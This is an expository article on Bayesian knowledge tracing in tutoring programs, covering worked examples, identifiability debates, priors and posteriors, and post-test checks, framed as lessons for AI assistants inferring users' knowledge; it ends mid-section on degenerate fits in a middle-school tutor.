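# Inferring a person's hidden mental state in order to help them: lessons from knowledge tracing for AI assistants

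## The problem, and how a tutoring program estimates what a student knows

Knowledge tracing means estimating what a student knows from their answers and updating the estimate after each one. Tutoring programs have done this in classrooms since the 1990s, using the estimate to decide whether a student gets another problem on the same skill or moves on to the next skill. The program has to infer the student's knowledge from typed answers, and a student can get a problem right by luck or wrong by carelessness.

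Anyone whose help depends on what another person knows, feels or wants has to infer it, because it can't be observed directly. A doctor has to work out how much pain a patient is in. An AI assistant asked about a tax form has to work out what the person already understands and what they are trying to get done. Tutoring is unusual among these cases because it has about thirty years of records and ways to check whether the inferences were accurate.

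### The general problem

The problem has four parts. The first is the latent state, the fact about the person that the helper must infer, such as whether a student knows how to add fractions. The second is the observation model, the assumed link between that state and visible behaviour, such as how often a student who can add fractions gets a sum right and how often one who can't gets it right anyway. The third is a rule for how the state changes as people learn, forget and change their minds, partly as a result of the help. The fourth is the choice of help, which depends on the estimate of the state.

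Researchers often model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions without seeing the true state. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) applies this model to tutoring by conversation. The tutor picks a topic, gets a noisy reply, and revises an estimate of whether the student has mastered that topic. Even a complete record of the conversation leaves real uncertainty about mastery. *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget* (2021) divides each step into inferring the learner's characteristics and selecting the next item, where the only evidence is whether the learner recalled the last one.

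The inference half of the job is an application of Bayes' rule. For a state that can change after each answer, it looks like this:

P(new state, given the answer) ∝ the sum, over every possible old state, of P(old state) × P(answer | old state) × P(new state | old state)

P(answer | old state) is the observation model, and P(new state | old state) is the rule for change. Only the answer comes from the person at that moment. Everything else in the formula is an assumption or a number somebody estimated earlier, usually from other people's data.

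### Three kinds of success

A helper built on this plan can succeed in three ways. It can predict the person's behaviour. It can estimate their hidden state accurately, so that about nine in ten students with an estimate of 0.9 know the skill. And it can benefit them, so that they learn more or waste less time than they would have with some other kind of help.

Prediction is the easiest of these to check, because the program logs the student's next answer. The log doesn't contain the latent state, so to test recovery, researchers either simulate students whose knowledge they have set themselves or give real students a post-test, a test taken outside the tutoring program. To test benefit, they compare students with others who got different help.

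A model can predict well even when its parameter estimates are wrong. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide to fitting models in biology, illustrates this with the function f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. The output is 1.01 when θ is 100 and 1.005 when θ is 200, so someone could be wrong about θ by a factor of two and still predict the output almost perfectly. Preston and colleagues add that this may be harmless if only the output matters, but a parameter that hardly matters in the original setting can become critical when people use the model elsewhere. Tutoring involves such a change of setting, because developers fit the model to answers given inside the program and then rely on it to decide when a student is ready to leave.

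Accurately inferring what a student knows also doesn't guarantee that the student benefits. A tutor could know that a student hasn't grasped a skill and respond with twenty more problems that don't teach it.

### Identifiable, practically identifiable, misspecified

An inference about a hidden state can fail because even unlimited data of the kind collected couldn't determine the state, because there is too little data, or because the model is wrong.

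A parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions of the observable data. Preston and colleagues give the curve θ₁ × exp(θ₂x + θ₃) as an example of a model that fails this test. For any fixed θ₂, the curve is the same at every value of x whether θ₁ is 2 and θ₃ is 0, or θ₁ is 1 and θ₃ is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). More observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between these two cases, so the only remedy is to change the model or measure something else.

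A parameter is practically identifiable if people can estimate it usefully from the amount and kind of data they actually have. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) points out that the idea still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. What counts as useful also depends on the purpose. In *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, Slater and Baker simulated classes of students with known characteristics, fitted a knowledge-tracing model to the simulated answers, and measured how far the fitted values scattered around the true ones. One of those values was the chance that a student learns a skill at each attempt. When the true chance was 0.15 and the class had 25 students, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.107, so an estimate of 0.05 or 0.25 would not have been unusual. With 500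 students, it was 0.022. The fitted model was correct in both cases, because the same model had generated the data, and only the class size differed.

A model is misspecified when it makes false assumptions about the process that produced the data. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes a case from an algebra tutor. Students had to put a given time into a quadratic formula to find the height of a projectile, often twice in the same problem. The tutor's designers had treated this as one skill, but error rates fell on the second use within a problem and rose again at the start of the next problem. Students had to recall the method the first time, but could repeat what they had just done the second time. When the model treated both uses as a single skill, the estimated chance of learning at each attempt was 0.44. When it treated them as separate skills,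 the estimates were 0.22 for recalling the method and 0.94 for repeating it.

The figure of 0.44 describes neither skill. More data would not have helped, because a misspecified model can still be identifiable, and a larger sample then only estimates the wrong number more precisely. Some misspecification is probably unavoidable here. Pei, Sales and colleagues (2025), who study how the effects of tutoring programs vary between students, assume that any model of students' latent characteristics will be somewhat misspecified. The practical question is how much this harms each of the three kinds of success.

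### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The standard model for this work is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). It comes from a group at Carnegie Mellon University that began building tutoring programs in the early 1980s, at first to test the psychologist John Anderson's theory of how people acquire skills. The theory suggested a style of teaching that Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe as brief instruction followed by a lot of guided practice. It also treated a skill as a collection of small rules, such as "if the goal is to solve 2x = 12, divide both sides by the number in front of x".

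Once a skill is a list of rules, a program can track a student's knowledge of each one. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* describes an early version of this method, in a computer programming tutor that contained several hundred rules and kept a running probability that each student had learned each rule. The paper people usually cite is *Knowledge tracing* (Corbett and Anderson, 1994). Corbett and colleagues call the arithmetic a variation on a scheme that Richard Atkinson published in 1972 in a paper on learning foreign vocabulary.

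In BKT a student either knows a skill or doesn't, with nothing in between. Four probabilities describe each skill:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge, P(L₀) | The student knows the skill before the first problem | 0.36 |
| Learning, P(T) | A student who doesn't know the skill learns it at a given attempt | 0.10 |
| Guess, P(G) | A student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway | 0.30 |
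| Slip, P(S) | A student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway | 0.05 |

Guess and slip make up the observation model. Learning is the rule for change. Write P(L) for the current estimate that the student knows the skill. After a right answer, the program revises it to

P(L | right) = P(L) × (1 − P(S)) ÷ [P(L) × (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L)) × P(G)]

and after a wrong answer to

P(L | wrong) = P(L) × P(S) ÷ [P(L) × P(S) + (1 − P(L)) × (1 − P(G))].

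Each formula takes the chance of seeing that answer from a student who knows the skill and divides it by the chance of seeing it from any student. The program then allows for the possibility that the student has just learned something from the attempt:

new P(L) = P(L | answer) + (1 − P(L | answer)) × P(T).

The model also gives a prediction for the next answer, and it is this prediction that researchers compare with the logs:

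P(right) = P(L) × (1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L)) × P(G).

These equations leave out a good deal of psychology. In the standard version, students never forget. The chance of learning is the same at the first attempt as at the tenth, and the same after a right answer as after a wrong one. Each skill is calculated separately, so evidence about one doesn't affect the estimate for another. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching materials on the subject, only the first attempt at each item counts, and most systems score a request for help as a wrong answer.

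In the Carnegie Mellon tutors, Corbett and colleagues fitted the four values to the answers of a representative group of students who had already worked through the material. The programs then adjusted the values for each new student, using four weights based on how many errors that student made in the required problems of a section. Each weight multiplies the odds, so a weight of 2 changes a learning probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) to odds of 2 to 9, a probability of about 0.18.

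These tutors choose how to help in a very simple way. The program keeps setting problems until its estimate for every rule in the section reaches the mastery threshold of 0.95, and then the student moves on.

### One student, three answers

The table's last column gives the values that Van de Sande (2013) used in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* to plot the behaviour of the equations. Suppose a student starts with a 0.36 probability of knowing the skill and gets the first problem right. A student who knew the skill would do so with probability 0.95, and one who didn't with probability 0.30. The revised estimate is therefore (0.36 × 0.95) / (0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.30) = 0.342 / 0.534, or about 0.64. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.36, for learning, brings it to about 0.68. The other rows repeat the calculation.

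| Answer | Estimate before | Predicted chance of a right answer | After Bayes' rule | After allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, right | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Second, right | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Third, right | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Third, wrong instead | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

After three right answers, the estimated probability that the student knows the skill is above 0.95, and the tutor stops giving practice on it. If the model is correct, about one in 27 students with this record still doesn't know the skill. A wrong third answer changes the estimate much more than a right one does, moving it most of the way back to its starting value.

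The lopsidedness is easier to see in odds. With these parameters, a right answer multiplies the odds that the student knows the skill by 0.95/0.30, or a little over 3. A wrong answer divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14, so one wrong answer outweighs two right ones. The student who missed the third problem now needs three more right answers in a row, which raise the estimate to 0.72, 0.90 and 0.97. This student finishes after six problems, compared with three for the other student. The student may have known the skill all along and mistyped, which would make the extra problems a waste of time, or may have got the first two answers right by luck and badly needed the practice. The 0.35 in the table is the model's probability that the student knew the skill and mistyped.

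Wrong answers can't push the estimate to zero, because the student has some chance of learning on every attempt. Van de Sande derives the value the estimate approaches as wrong answers continue, (1 − P(G)) × P(T) ÷ (1 − P(G) − P(S)), which is about 0.11 for this student.

The amount of practice a student gets depends heavily on the guess rate. If the other three values stay the same, lowering the guess rate from 0.30 to 0.10 means two right answers are enough for mastery, while raising it to 0.50 means the student needs five. A student could behave identically in all three cases and still get different amounts of practice because of a number they can't influence. It therefore matters whether the data can determine the guess rate. Researchers have disputed this, because quite different sets of parameters can give the same average predictions.

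### Where tutoring programs use it

By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 American schools in 14 states were teaching algebra and geometry courses built around the Carnegie Mellon tutors. The product line became known as Cognitive Tutor, and Slater and Baker later wrote that hundreds of thousands of students used it each year. Its successor in mathematics is MATHia, sold by Carnegie Learning. LASER Institute's *Module 1* (2024), a tutorial for education researchers, summarises a study that fitted BKT to the work of 5,856 students who used MATHia in 12 middle and high schools in 2021–22.

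Newer models predict answers better than BKT, but *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) calls BKT one of the most widely used student models, and *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) notes that it remains in production use. The usual explanation for its continued use is that teachers and researchers can interpret it. A teacher can act on an estimate that a student "probably knows how to add fractions", but can do much less with the several hundred unlabelled numbers inside a neural network.

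Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs over WhatsApp and has had more than 63,000 users in seven African countries, uses this kind of estimate. *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) examines the mastery threshold using Rori's records. It traces the 0.95 threshold to Corbett and Anderson and describes it as widely adopted, though other systems have used 0.8, 0.9 or a separate threshold for each topic. Students who finished a lesson with an estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, against 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. Most of that gap seems to come from differences between the students and between the questions, because it shrank to about four percentage points when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for them. Rori also doesn't yet hold students back on the basis of the estimate. So the comparison shows that students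 with higher estimates tend to do better later, but not that a stricter threshold would improve their results.

BKT is also used to simulate learners. *BEAGLE* (2026) describes a software agent that imitates a student learning to program. The system grades the agent's code, runs the BKT equations on the results, and classifies each skill as unknown, partial or mastered, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. It then adds these labels to the agent's instructions, and the agent is supposed to behave accordingly. The parameters are standard values from earlier work, including a guess rate of 0.20 and a slip rate of 0.05.

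Classroom use complicates knowledge tracing. The high-school tutors had only two class periods a week, so their designers capped the number of problems in each section and promoted students who hit the cap, whether or not they had mastered the skills. At the main Pittsburgh site, an average of 18% of students mastered every skill in a section. Students at neighbouring computers also helped one another, which Corbett and colleagues thought could be good for learning but bad for knowledge tracing. The model's guess and slip rates don't account for answers supplied by another student.

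### Checks from outside the program

BKT infers a mental state under very favourable conditions. The state is a yes or no for each skill, the program can grade every answer, thousands of students have attempted the same problems, and researchers have had decades to find the faults. A post-test also lets researchers check the estimate without relying on the model's own predictions. It is hard to think of an equally good test for what a person wants.

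Corbett and colleagues describe such a check with 25 university students, who worked through five sections of a tutor for the programming language Lisp. Each did 38 required problems and then, on average, 29 more before reaching the mastery threshold on every rule. On three tests, the students got 88%, 81% and 81% of the exercises right, where the model had predicted 94%, 89% and 86%.

These predicted the class average fairly well, though they were consistently too high. They were less good at distinguishing between students. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, which was easy and left little room for differences, 0.36 on the second, and 0.66 on the third. Only the third correlation was clearly distinguishable from chance. Slater and Baker cite several later studies in which BKT also predicted performance on tests taken afterwards, so the general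 result does not depend on one small class.

In the group that practised to mastery, 56% of students scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of a second group of 21 students who did only the required problems. This large difference is evidence that the arrangement as a whole helped, but the mastery group also did about three-quarters more problems. To show that the estimates themselves helped, the study would need a comparison group that did the same number of extra problems without guidance from the model.

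In follow-up studies, the Carnegie Mellon researchers considered three explanations for the overprediction: students stopped trying on the tests, they had forgotten the material, or what they had learned in the tutor didn't carry over. Lack of effort didn't fit, since the students who fell short of their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting didn't fit either, because the order in which students had met the material made no difference to the size of the error. That left the third explanation. Some students had learned rules that worked only in the tutor, such as choosing whichever operation the on-screen display of skills had not yet ticked off.

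The model tended to overestimate students more when they had a weaker grasp of the underlying facts about the language. The correlation between a student's score on factual knowledge and the size of the overestimate was −0.63. In a study of 16 students, adding factual knowledge to the model raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the last test from 0.57 to 0.81.

They then had 18 students use the standard tutor and 21 use a version that gave extra feedback about data structures and what each operation does. Both groups worked to the same mastery threshold and took nearly the same number of problems to reach it, averaging 39.8 with the standard version and 38.7 with the other. On the test that followed, the standard group averaged 86% and the extra-feedback group averaged 96%. Half of the standard group scored 90% or better, compared with nine in ten of the extra-feedback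 group.

The groups were small and came from a selective university, and the test exercises were much like those in the tutor, so this was a fairly easy test of whether knowledge carries over. Even so, it showed that one group knew the material considerably better than the other, a difference that their answers in the tutor had not revealed. The program had estimated that both groups had mastered the material after about the same amount of work.

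## Three models with the same average predictions: the dispute over identifiability

Beck and Chang (2007) argued in *Identifiability* that no number of student answers is enough to determine the guess rate. They worked with the Reading Tutor, a Carnegie Mellon program that uses speech recognition to mark each word a child reads aloud as right or wrong. If they were correct, the amount of practice a student gets would depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good models. Later work showed that their mathematics was wrong, but much of their practical concern still holds.

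### One performance curve, three knowledge curves

Beck and Chang's argument rests on three sets of BKT parameters, all with a learning rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. The sets differ in the guess rate and in how many students know the skill at the start.

| | Guess rate 0 | Guess rate 0.30 | Guess rate 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Share of right answers, first attempt | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
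| Share of right answers, tenth attempt | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Share who know the skill, tenth attempt | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The worked example of the student with three answers uses the middle set. The guess rate of 0.53 is similar to that of the Reading Tutor, whose speech recogniser often accepts words the child has misread.

Anyone who plots the share of right answers at each attempt gets the same curve from all three sets. The curves for knowledge are far apart. With a guess rate of zero, more than half the class knew the skill before starting, while with a guess rate of 0.53 hardly anyone did. Beck and Chang calculated that the average student would need 24 practice opportunities to reach a 95% chance of knowing the skill in the first case and 32 in the second. (The parameters as printed give about 21 and 29, so their learning rate was probably nearer 0.09, but the gap of eight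 is the same.)

They distinguished this from a familiar problem in model fitting, where software returns a mediocre answer because it can't find the best one. Here, they argued, infinitely many answers are tied for best, and which one the software returns has nothing to do with the students. They concluded that more data would not help, and that researchers in the field had been wrong to treat accurate predictions as evidence that a model describes a student's knowledge accurately.

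### Why the average curve contains only three quantities

Beck and Chang didn't explain where the matching sets came from. Van de Sande did, with a short derivation.

Let j be the number of attempts a student has already made. BKT has no forgetting, so the only change in a class is that some of the students who lack the skill learn it. The share who still lack it shrinks by a factor of 1 − T at each attempt, where T is the learning rate:

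share without the skill after j attempts = (1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

Here L₀ is initial knowledge. With S for the slip rate and G for the guess rate, a student who has the skill answers correctly with probability 1 − S, and one who lacks it is less likely to do so by 1 − S − G. The average chance of a right answer is therefore

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)^j

The guess rate and initial knowledge appear only inside the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), which van de Sande calls A. So the curve depends on three quantities, S, T and A, although the model has four parameters. A is the distance between the class's starting performance and its ceiling of 1 − S. In Beck and Chang's example, that distance is about 0.42. This could be because 44% of students lack the skill and each is 95 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than a student who has it, or because 99% lack it and each is 42 points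 less likely. A decrease in initial knowledge can therefore cancel an increase in the guess rate, leaving the curve unchanged.

One common way of fitting BKT compares the model's average prediction at each attempt with the share of students who got that attempt right. This discards the information that separates the guess rate from initial knowledge, so Beck and Chang's complaint is entirely justified when the model is fitted this way.

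### What whole sequences of answers add

A tutoring program's log records which student gave which answer, and that turns out to be enough. Take the chance that a student gets the first two problems both right. Students who knew the skill from the start do so with probability (1 − S)². The others have to guess the first answer, and then either learn the skill and avoid a slip or fail to learn it and guess again. Altogether:

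P(both right) = L₀(1 − S)² + (1 − L₀) × G × [T(1 − S) + (1 − T)G]

For a guess rate of 0.30 this is 0.36 × 0.9025 + 0.64 × 0.30 × 0.365, or about 0.395. For the other two sets it is 0.505 and 0.309. The full set of possibilities looks like this:

| First two answers | Guess rate 0 | Guess rate 0.30 | Guess rate 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.505 | 0.395 | 0.309 |
| Right, wrong | 0.027 | 0.139 | 0.225 |
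| Wrong, right | 0.068 | 0.181 | 0.267 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.199 |

In a school with 1,000 students, the three models predict that about 505, 395 and 309 students, respectively, would get both problems right, so looking at each student's pair of answers would distinguish the models. If students never guess, mostly the same students get each problem right, and a student who got the first right has a 95% chance of getting the second right. If the guess rate is 0.53 and students have almost no initial knowledge, right answers are spread almost at random. A student then has a 58% chance of getting the second problem right after getting the first right, and a 57% chance after getting it wrong.

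The models also lead a tutor to treat individual students differently. If a student gets every problem right, the estimate in the model with a guess rate of zero reaches the 0.95 mastery threshold after one answer, because under that model only a student who knows the skill can answer correctly. With a guess rate of 0.30 it takes three right answers, and with 0.53 it takes eight.

Van de Sande noticed this by examining the formulas that revise the estimate after a right answer and after a wrong one. The guess rate enters the two formulas differently, so no adjustment of the other parameters can make up for a change in it in both at once. He concluded that the identifiability problem disappears as long as the records contain both right and wrong answers, and he recommended fitting BKT by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed sequences most probable.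 But his argument concerns how the estimate changes, so it doesn't establish identifiability, which depends on the probabilities of the answers. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, used the fact that BKT is a two-state hidden Markov model, meaning that an unseen state changes step by step and each observation depends only on the current state. They applied an existing theorem about such models to show that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its parameters.

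### How many answers it takes

Two answers per student are too few to determine the four unknown parameters. Two answers can come out in four ways, and the four probabilities must add up to one, so the data provide only three free quantities. Three answers can come out in eight ways, which gives seven.

Having enough quantities doesn't guarantee that they determine the parameters, but in BKT they do, and ordinary algebra is enough to show it. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the shares of students who get the first, second and third problems right. From the average curve,

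c₂ − c₁ = A × T and c₃ − c₂ = A × T × (1 − T)

Dividing the second difference by the first gives 1 − T, and so the learning rate. Dividing c₂ − c₁ by T gives A, and the slip rate is 1 − c₁ − A. That uses up the averages. The guess rate then comes from the pairs, because the formula for two right answers simplifies to

P(both right) = (1 − S)² − A × [(1 − S) + (1 − T)G]

in which G is now the only unknown. If 39.5% of students got both problems right, A is 0.416, and the learning and slip rates are 0.10 and 0.05, then G has to be 0.30. Initial knowledge follows from A.

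The algebra also shows when identification fails. If the guess rate equals 1 − S, students with and without the skill are equally likely to be right, so their answers carry no information about what they know. If everyone knows the skill at the start, nobody ever guesses or learns, so the guess and learning rates don't affect the answers. If the learning rate is 1, everyone has the skill by the second problem, so the guess rate and initial knowledge affect only the proportion of correct first answers, and that single number can't determine both.

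If the learning rate is zero, the average curve is flat and the recipe fails because its first division is by zero. Three answers can still show that the class contains two groups with different success rates, but not which group has the skill. We have to assume it is the group that does better.

Similar results hold for hidden Markov models in general. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade, 2012) treats past, present and future observations as three separate views of the present hidden state. It shows that, under fairly weak conditions, statistics on triples of observations are enough to recover the parameters, while statistics on pairs generally aren't. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) lists such conditions, which for BKT amount to a guess rate different from 1 − S, a learning rate below 1, and initial knowledge strictly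 between 0 and 1. The last condition is slightly stricter than necessary for BKT, since the algebra above still works when no student knows the skill at the start, as long as some learn it.

If BKT is the correct model of the students, Beck and Chang were therefore wrong to say that even ten times as much data would leave many sets of parameters fitting equally well. Those sets would fit the averages equally well, but not the sequences of answers.

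### The Reading Tutor study

Beck and Chang also had real data, and the results from it are harder to dismiss. In the 2002–03 school year, 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, read about 1.95 million words to the Reading Tutor. Beck and Chang treated each of the 3,532 distinct words as a separate skill. Using data from about half the children, they fitted one BKT model in the ordinary way and another with priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the data about which parameter values are likely. They then tested both models on the remaining children.

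Their priors work like imaginary observations. For initial knowledge, they used nine imaginary cases of a child who knows a word and six of a child who doesn't, for an average of 0.6. For learning, they used two successes and nine failures. They used one slip and fifteen cases without a slip, and nineteen correct guesses and nine incorrect ones. Fitting the model adds real observations to the imaginary ones, so estimates for a rare word stay close to the prior, while those for a common word can move well away from it.

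They compared the models' predictions using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Both models scored 0.653 on the children used for fitting. On the other children, the model with priors scored 0.620 and the model without them scored 0.614 (each ±0.002).

That is a tiny improvement, but the models implied very different things about learning. Beck and Chang picked three words at random from different points in the range of available data and calculated how much practice a child would need to master each.

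| Word | Amount of data (percentile) | Practice needed, with priors | Practice needed, without priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| bought | 75th | 24 | 302 |
| Rome | 50th | 16 | 5,306 |
| twist | 25th | 15 | 22,313 |

No child needs to read "twist" 22,313 times, and the problem extended beyond these three words. Without priors, 918 of the 3,532 words had a learning rate of 0.002 or lower, while with priors none did.

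The ambiguity of the average curve can't explain this result, because Beck and Chang fitted both models by expectation-maximisation, a method that searches for the parameters with the highest likelihood and works on each child's sequence of answers rather than on class averages. The three matching sets also share the same learning rate, which is the parameter that went wrong here. A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. Of the three words, the one with the least data had the most absurd result, although three words are a small sample. Noise from the speech recogniser may have made this worse. Beck and Chang's priors put the average guess rate at about 0.68 and the average slip rate at about 0.06, so a child who knew a word would be marked right 94% of the time and one who didn't 68% of the time. That is uncomfortably close to the case where answers carry no information. BKT may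 also have been a poor description of how these children learned to read.

The plausible numbers in the table also deserve some suspicion. Even before any data were fitted, the average values in Beck and Chang's priors implied that a child would master a word after about 11 attempts. The plausible results may therefore partly reflect their assumption that learning takes a reasonable amount of practice.

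The better evidence for the priors comes from outside the tutor. Children should be more likely to know common words than rare ones, and neither model had any information about how common a word is in English. Word frequency accounted for 1% of the variation in estimated initial knowledge without priors and 16% with them. The relationship is still weak, but it suggests that the priors removed noise from the estimates and didn't only make them look plausible.

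### Short records and flat likelihoods

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. With the limited data from a real class, the precision of the estimate depends on how sharply the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best values. If it hardly falls, the estimate could land almost anywhere along a long, nearly level ridge in the likelihood, even though the model is technically identifiable.

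The ridge in BKT runs along the parameter combinations that give the same average curve. One such combination has a guess rate of 0.30 and initial knowledge of 0.36, and a nearby one has a guess rate of 0.20 and initial knowledge of about 0.45. The chance of two right answers is 0.395 under the first and 0.432 under the second. With two answers per student, even a researcher who already knew the learning and slip rates would need about 700 students for that difference to be twice its standard error. Halving the gap between the guess rates would roughly quadruple the number of students needed.

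The learning rate is no easier to estimate. In the recipe above, it comes from the ratio of two small differences, 0.042 and 0.037 in this example. With 500 students, the first has a standard error of about 0.025. In practice, nobody would estimate the learning rate from three averages. Fitting longer sequences by maximum likelihood does much better, as Slater and Baker showed with simulated classes. But many records are short because the tutor ends a student's log for a skill at the mastery threshold.

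Even when the data determine the best parameters, they can be hard to find. Expectation-maximisation starts from a guess and improves it step by step, and Anandkumar and colleagues point out that it can converge slowly and stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Two researchers who start from different guesses can therefore get different parameters from the same log, even when only one set of parameters maximises the likelihood.

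These difficulties look much the same to someone fitting a model, which may be why the field took so long to separate them. In *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016) called the identifiability problem well recognised but still poorly understood, and mentioned it alongside degenerate fits, where the best-fitting parameters contradict their intended meanings. Doroudi and Brunskill argue that degenerate fits are a real but separate problem. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024), who work at Amazon, still list multiple viable sets of parameters and solutions that are only locally best among the problems of fitting BKT.

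Beck and Chang's advice to distrust a model's estimates of what students know is sounder than their reason for it. More data does help, but a particular school may never have enough.

### What priors and full posteriors can add

If many solutions fit the data almost equally well, researchers can sensibly either use outside knowledge to choose between them, as Beck and Chang did, or stop reporting a single answer.

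Pradhan and colleagues built StanBKT to do both. Most BKT software returns one best value for each parameter, but StanBKT can return a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values given the data and the priors. Where the guess rate and initial knowledge trade off against each other, the posterior contains the whole range of combinations, so a researcher can see that neither value is well determined.

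Uncertainty about the parameters also makes the estimates for individual students uncertain. In a demonstration with simulated data, before one student's first answer, the program estimated a 0.451 probability that the student knew the skill, with a standard deviation of 0.058. After a wrong answer, the estimate fell to 0.077, with a standard deviation of 0.011. The standard deviations reflect doubt about the parameters. Ordinary BKT software gives only the estimated probability.

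The same demonstration is a reason not to read too much into these ranges. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students working on 30 problems, kept a random 80% of the answers, and fitted a version of BKT that allows forgetting.

| Parameter | True value | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.40 | 0.452 | 0.055 |
| Learning | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
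| Forgetting | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Guess | 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.011 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.006 |

Three of the five estimates are within about one standard deviation of the truth. The estimates of the slip and forgetting rates are both off by more than two standard deviations, and the estimated forgetting rate is over twice the true one. This is a single simulated data set, so the errors may be bad luck and don't show that the method is unreliable. But the conditions were ideal, since the model was correct and the records were far longer than most tutors collect for one skill. Even so, a researcher who trusted the posterior would have been confident in a forgetting rate that was far too high.

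How the software computes the posterior also matters. The most faithful method draws thousands of samples and is slow. Pradhan and colleagues warn that variational inference, a faster approximation, often understates the uncertainty and simplifies the dependencies between parameters. The difficulty with BKT is such a dependency, so someone who uses variational inference may not see it.

When the data can't distinguish between two sets of parameters, the prior alone determines which is more probable. If someone kept only the class averages, for example, this would be true of any two sets that predict the same averages, however many students there were. Beck and Chang anticipated the complaint that the numbers in their prior were arbitrary. They replied that leaving out the prior amounts to assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which is hard to defend for something like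 the slip rate. That's a fair reply, but it justifies having some prior, not the particular one they chose. They accepted that researchers working on another tutor would have to develop their own.

Pradhan and colleagues say that priors may not prevent degenerate solutions or deal sufficiently with identifiability, so StanBKT also forbids guess and slip rates above 0.5. This limit is probably harmless for typed algebra answers, but it would have been a mistake in the Reading Tutor, where Beck and Chang expected a guess rate of about 0.68 because of how the speech recogniser behaved. Posteriors are also calculated as if the model were correct, so they don't account for the possibility that it is wrong.

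### Collecting data that can settle the question

Researchers can design a study to prevent this ambiguity instead of using assumptions to resolve it afterward. *Designing Learning Intervention Studies* (Liu and Culpepper, 2025) gives the requirements for such a design for a broad class of models that can include several skills, each of which a student either knows or doesn't know.

Liu and Culpepper begin with two assumptions in the standard theory that don't suit education. The first is that people answer the same questions, or equivalent ones, each time. The second is that people can move from any hidden state to any other, which rules out permanent mastery. Students usually get new questions as they go along, and it is often reasonable to assume that over a few weeks of teaching they don't unlearn what they have mastered. Liu and Culpepper say researchers had been applying these models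 to learning without a theory that covered these conditions.

Their design for studies of learning has three main requirements. Students answer two separate sets of questions at the start. They answer one of those sets again at the next session. The initial sample must include students with every combination of skills, from none to all.

Suppose the study tests a single skill, such as adding fractions. A student answers both sets at the start with the same knowledge, so disagreement between the sets reflects guesses and slips, not learning. The repeated set has the same guess and slip rates both times, so a change in the results has to come from a change in the students. If everyone in the sample already knew how to add fractions, the study couldn't show how people without the skill answer. The questions also have to distinguish the hidden states well enough, and a student's starting state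 has to affect the probabilities of their later state.

Liu and Culpepper distinguish strict identifiability, where every allowed set of parameters can be recovered, from generic identifiability, which permits exceptions if a set of parameters drawn at random has zero probability of being one. BKT has such an exception when the guess rate equals exactly 1 − S. Liu and Culpepper consider generic identifiability adequate for most data analysis, and it allows less restrictive choices of questions. But it does not rule out parameters close to an exception, which produce a flat likelihood. Kostanian and Beklaryan similarly ask which practice schedules allow researchers to measure forgetting.

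Liu and Culpepper report that no known conditions guarantee identifiability when students answer one question at a time, with a different question each time and no forgetting. The parameters may still be recoverable, but the gap is awkward because an ordinary session with a tutoring program works this way.

BKT avoids the gap by assuming that all problems on a skill have the same guess and slip rates. Without that assumption, three answers to three different problems involve eight unknowns (three guess rates, three slip rates, a learning rate and initial knowledge) but only seven free quantities. Four answers give fifteen quantities for ten unknowns, so the count no longer rules out identification, but it doesn't prove it. The proof that BKT is identifiable therefore depends on problems being interchangeable, which a tutor's designers have to check for themselves.

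## Fitted models that contradict their own meaning: the Middle School Tutor

Even when the data determine a single best set of parameters, those parameters may not make sense. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008) found that this was common in a Cognitive Tutor for middle school mathematics. They fitted BKT to the work of 232 students on 171,987 problem steps covering 253 skills. For about three-quarters of the skills, the best-fitting guess or slip rate was above one half. A slip rate of 0.6 would mean that students who know a skill usually get it wrong.

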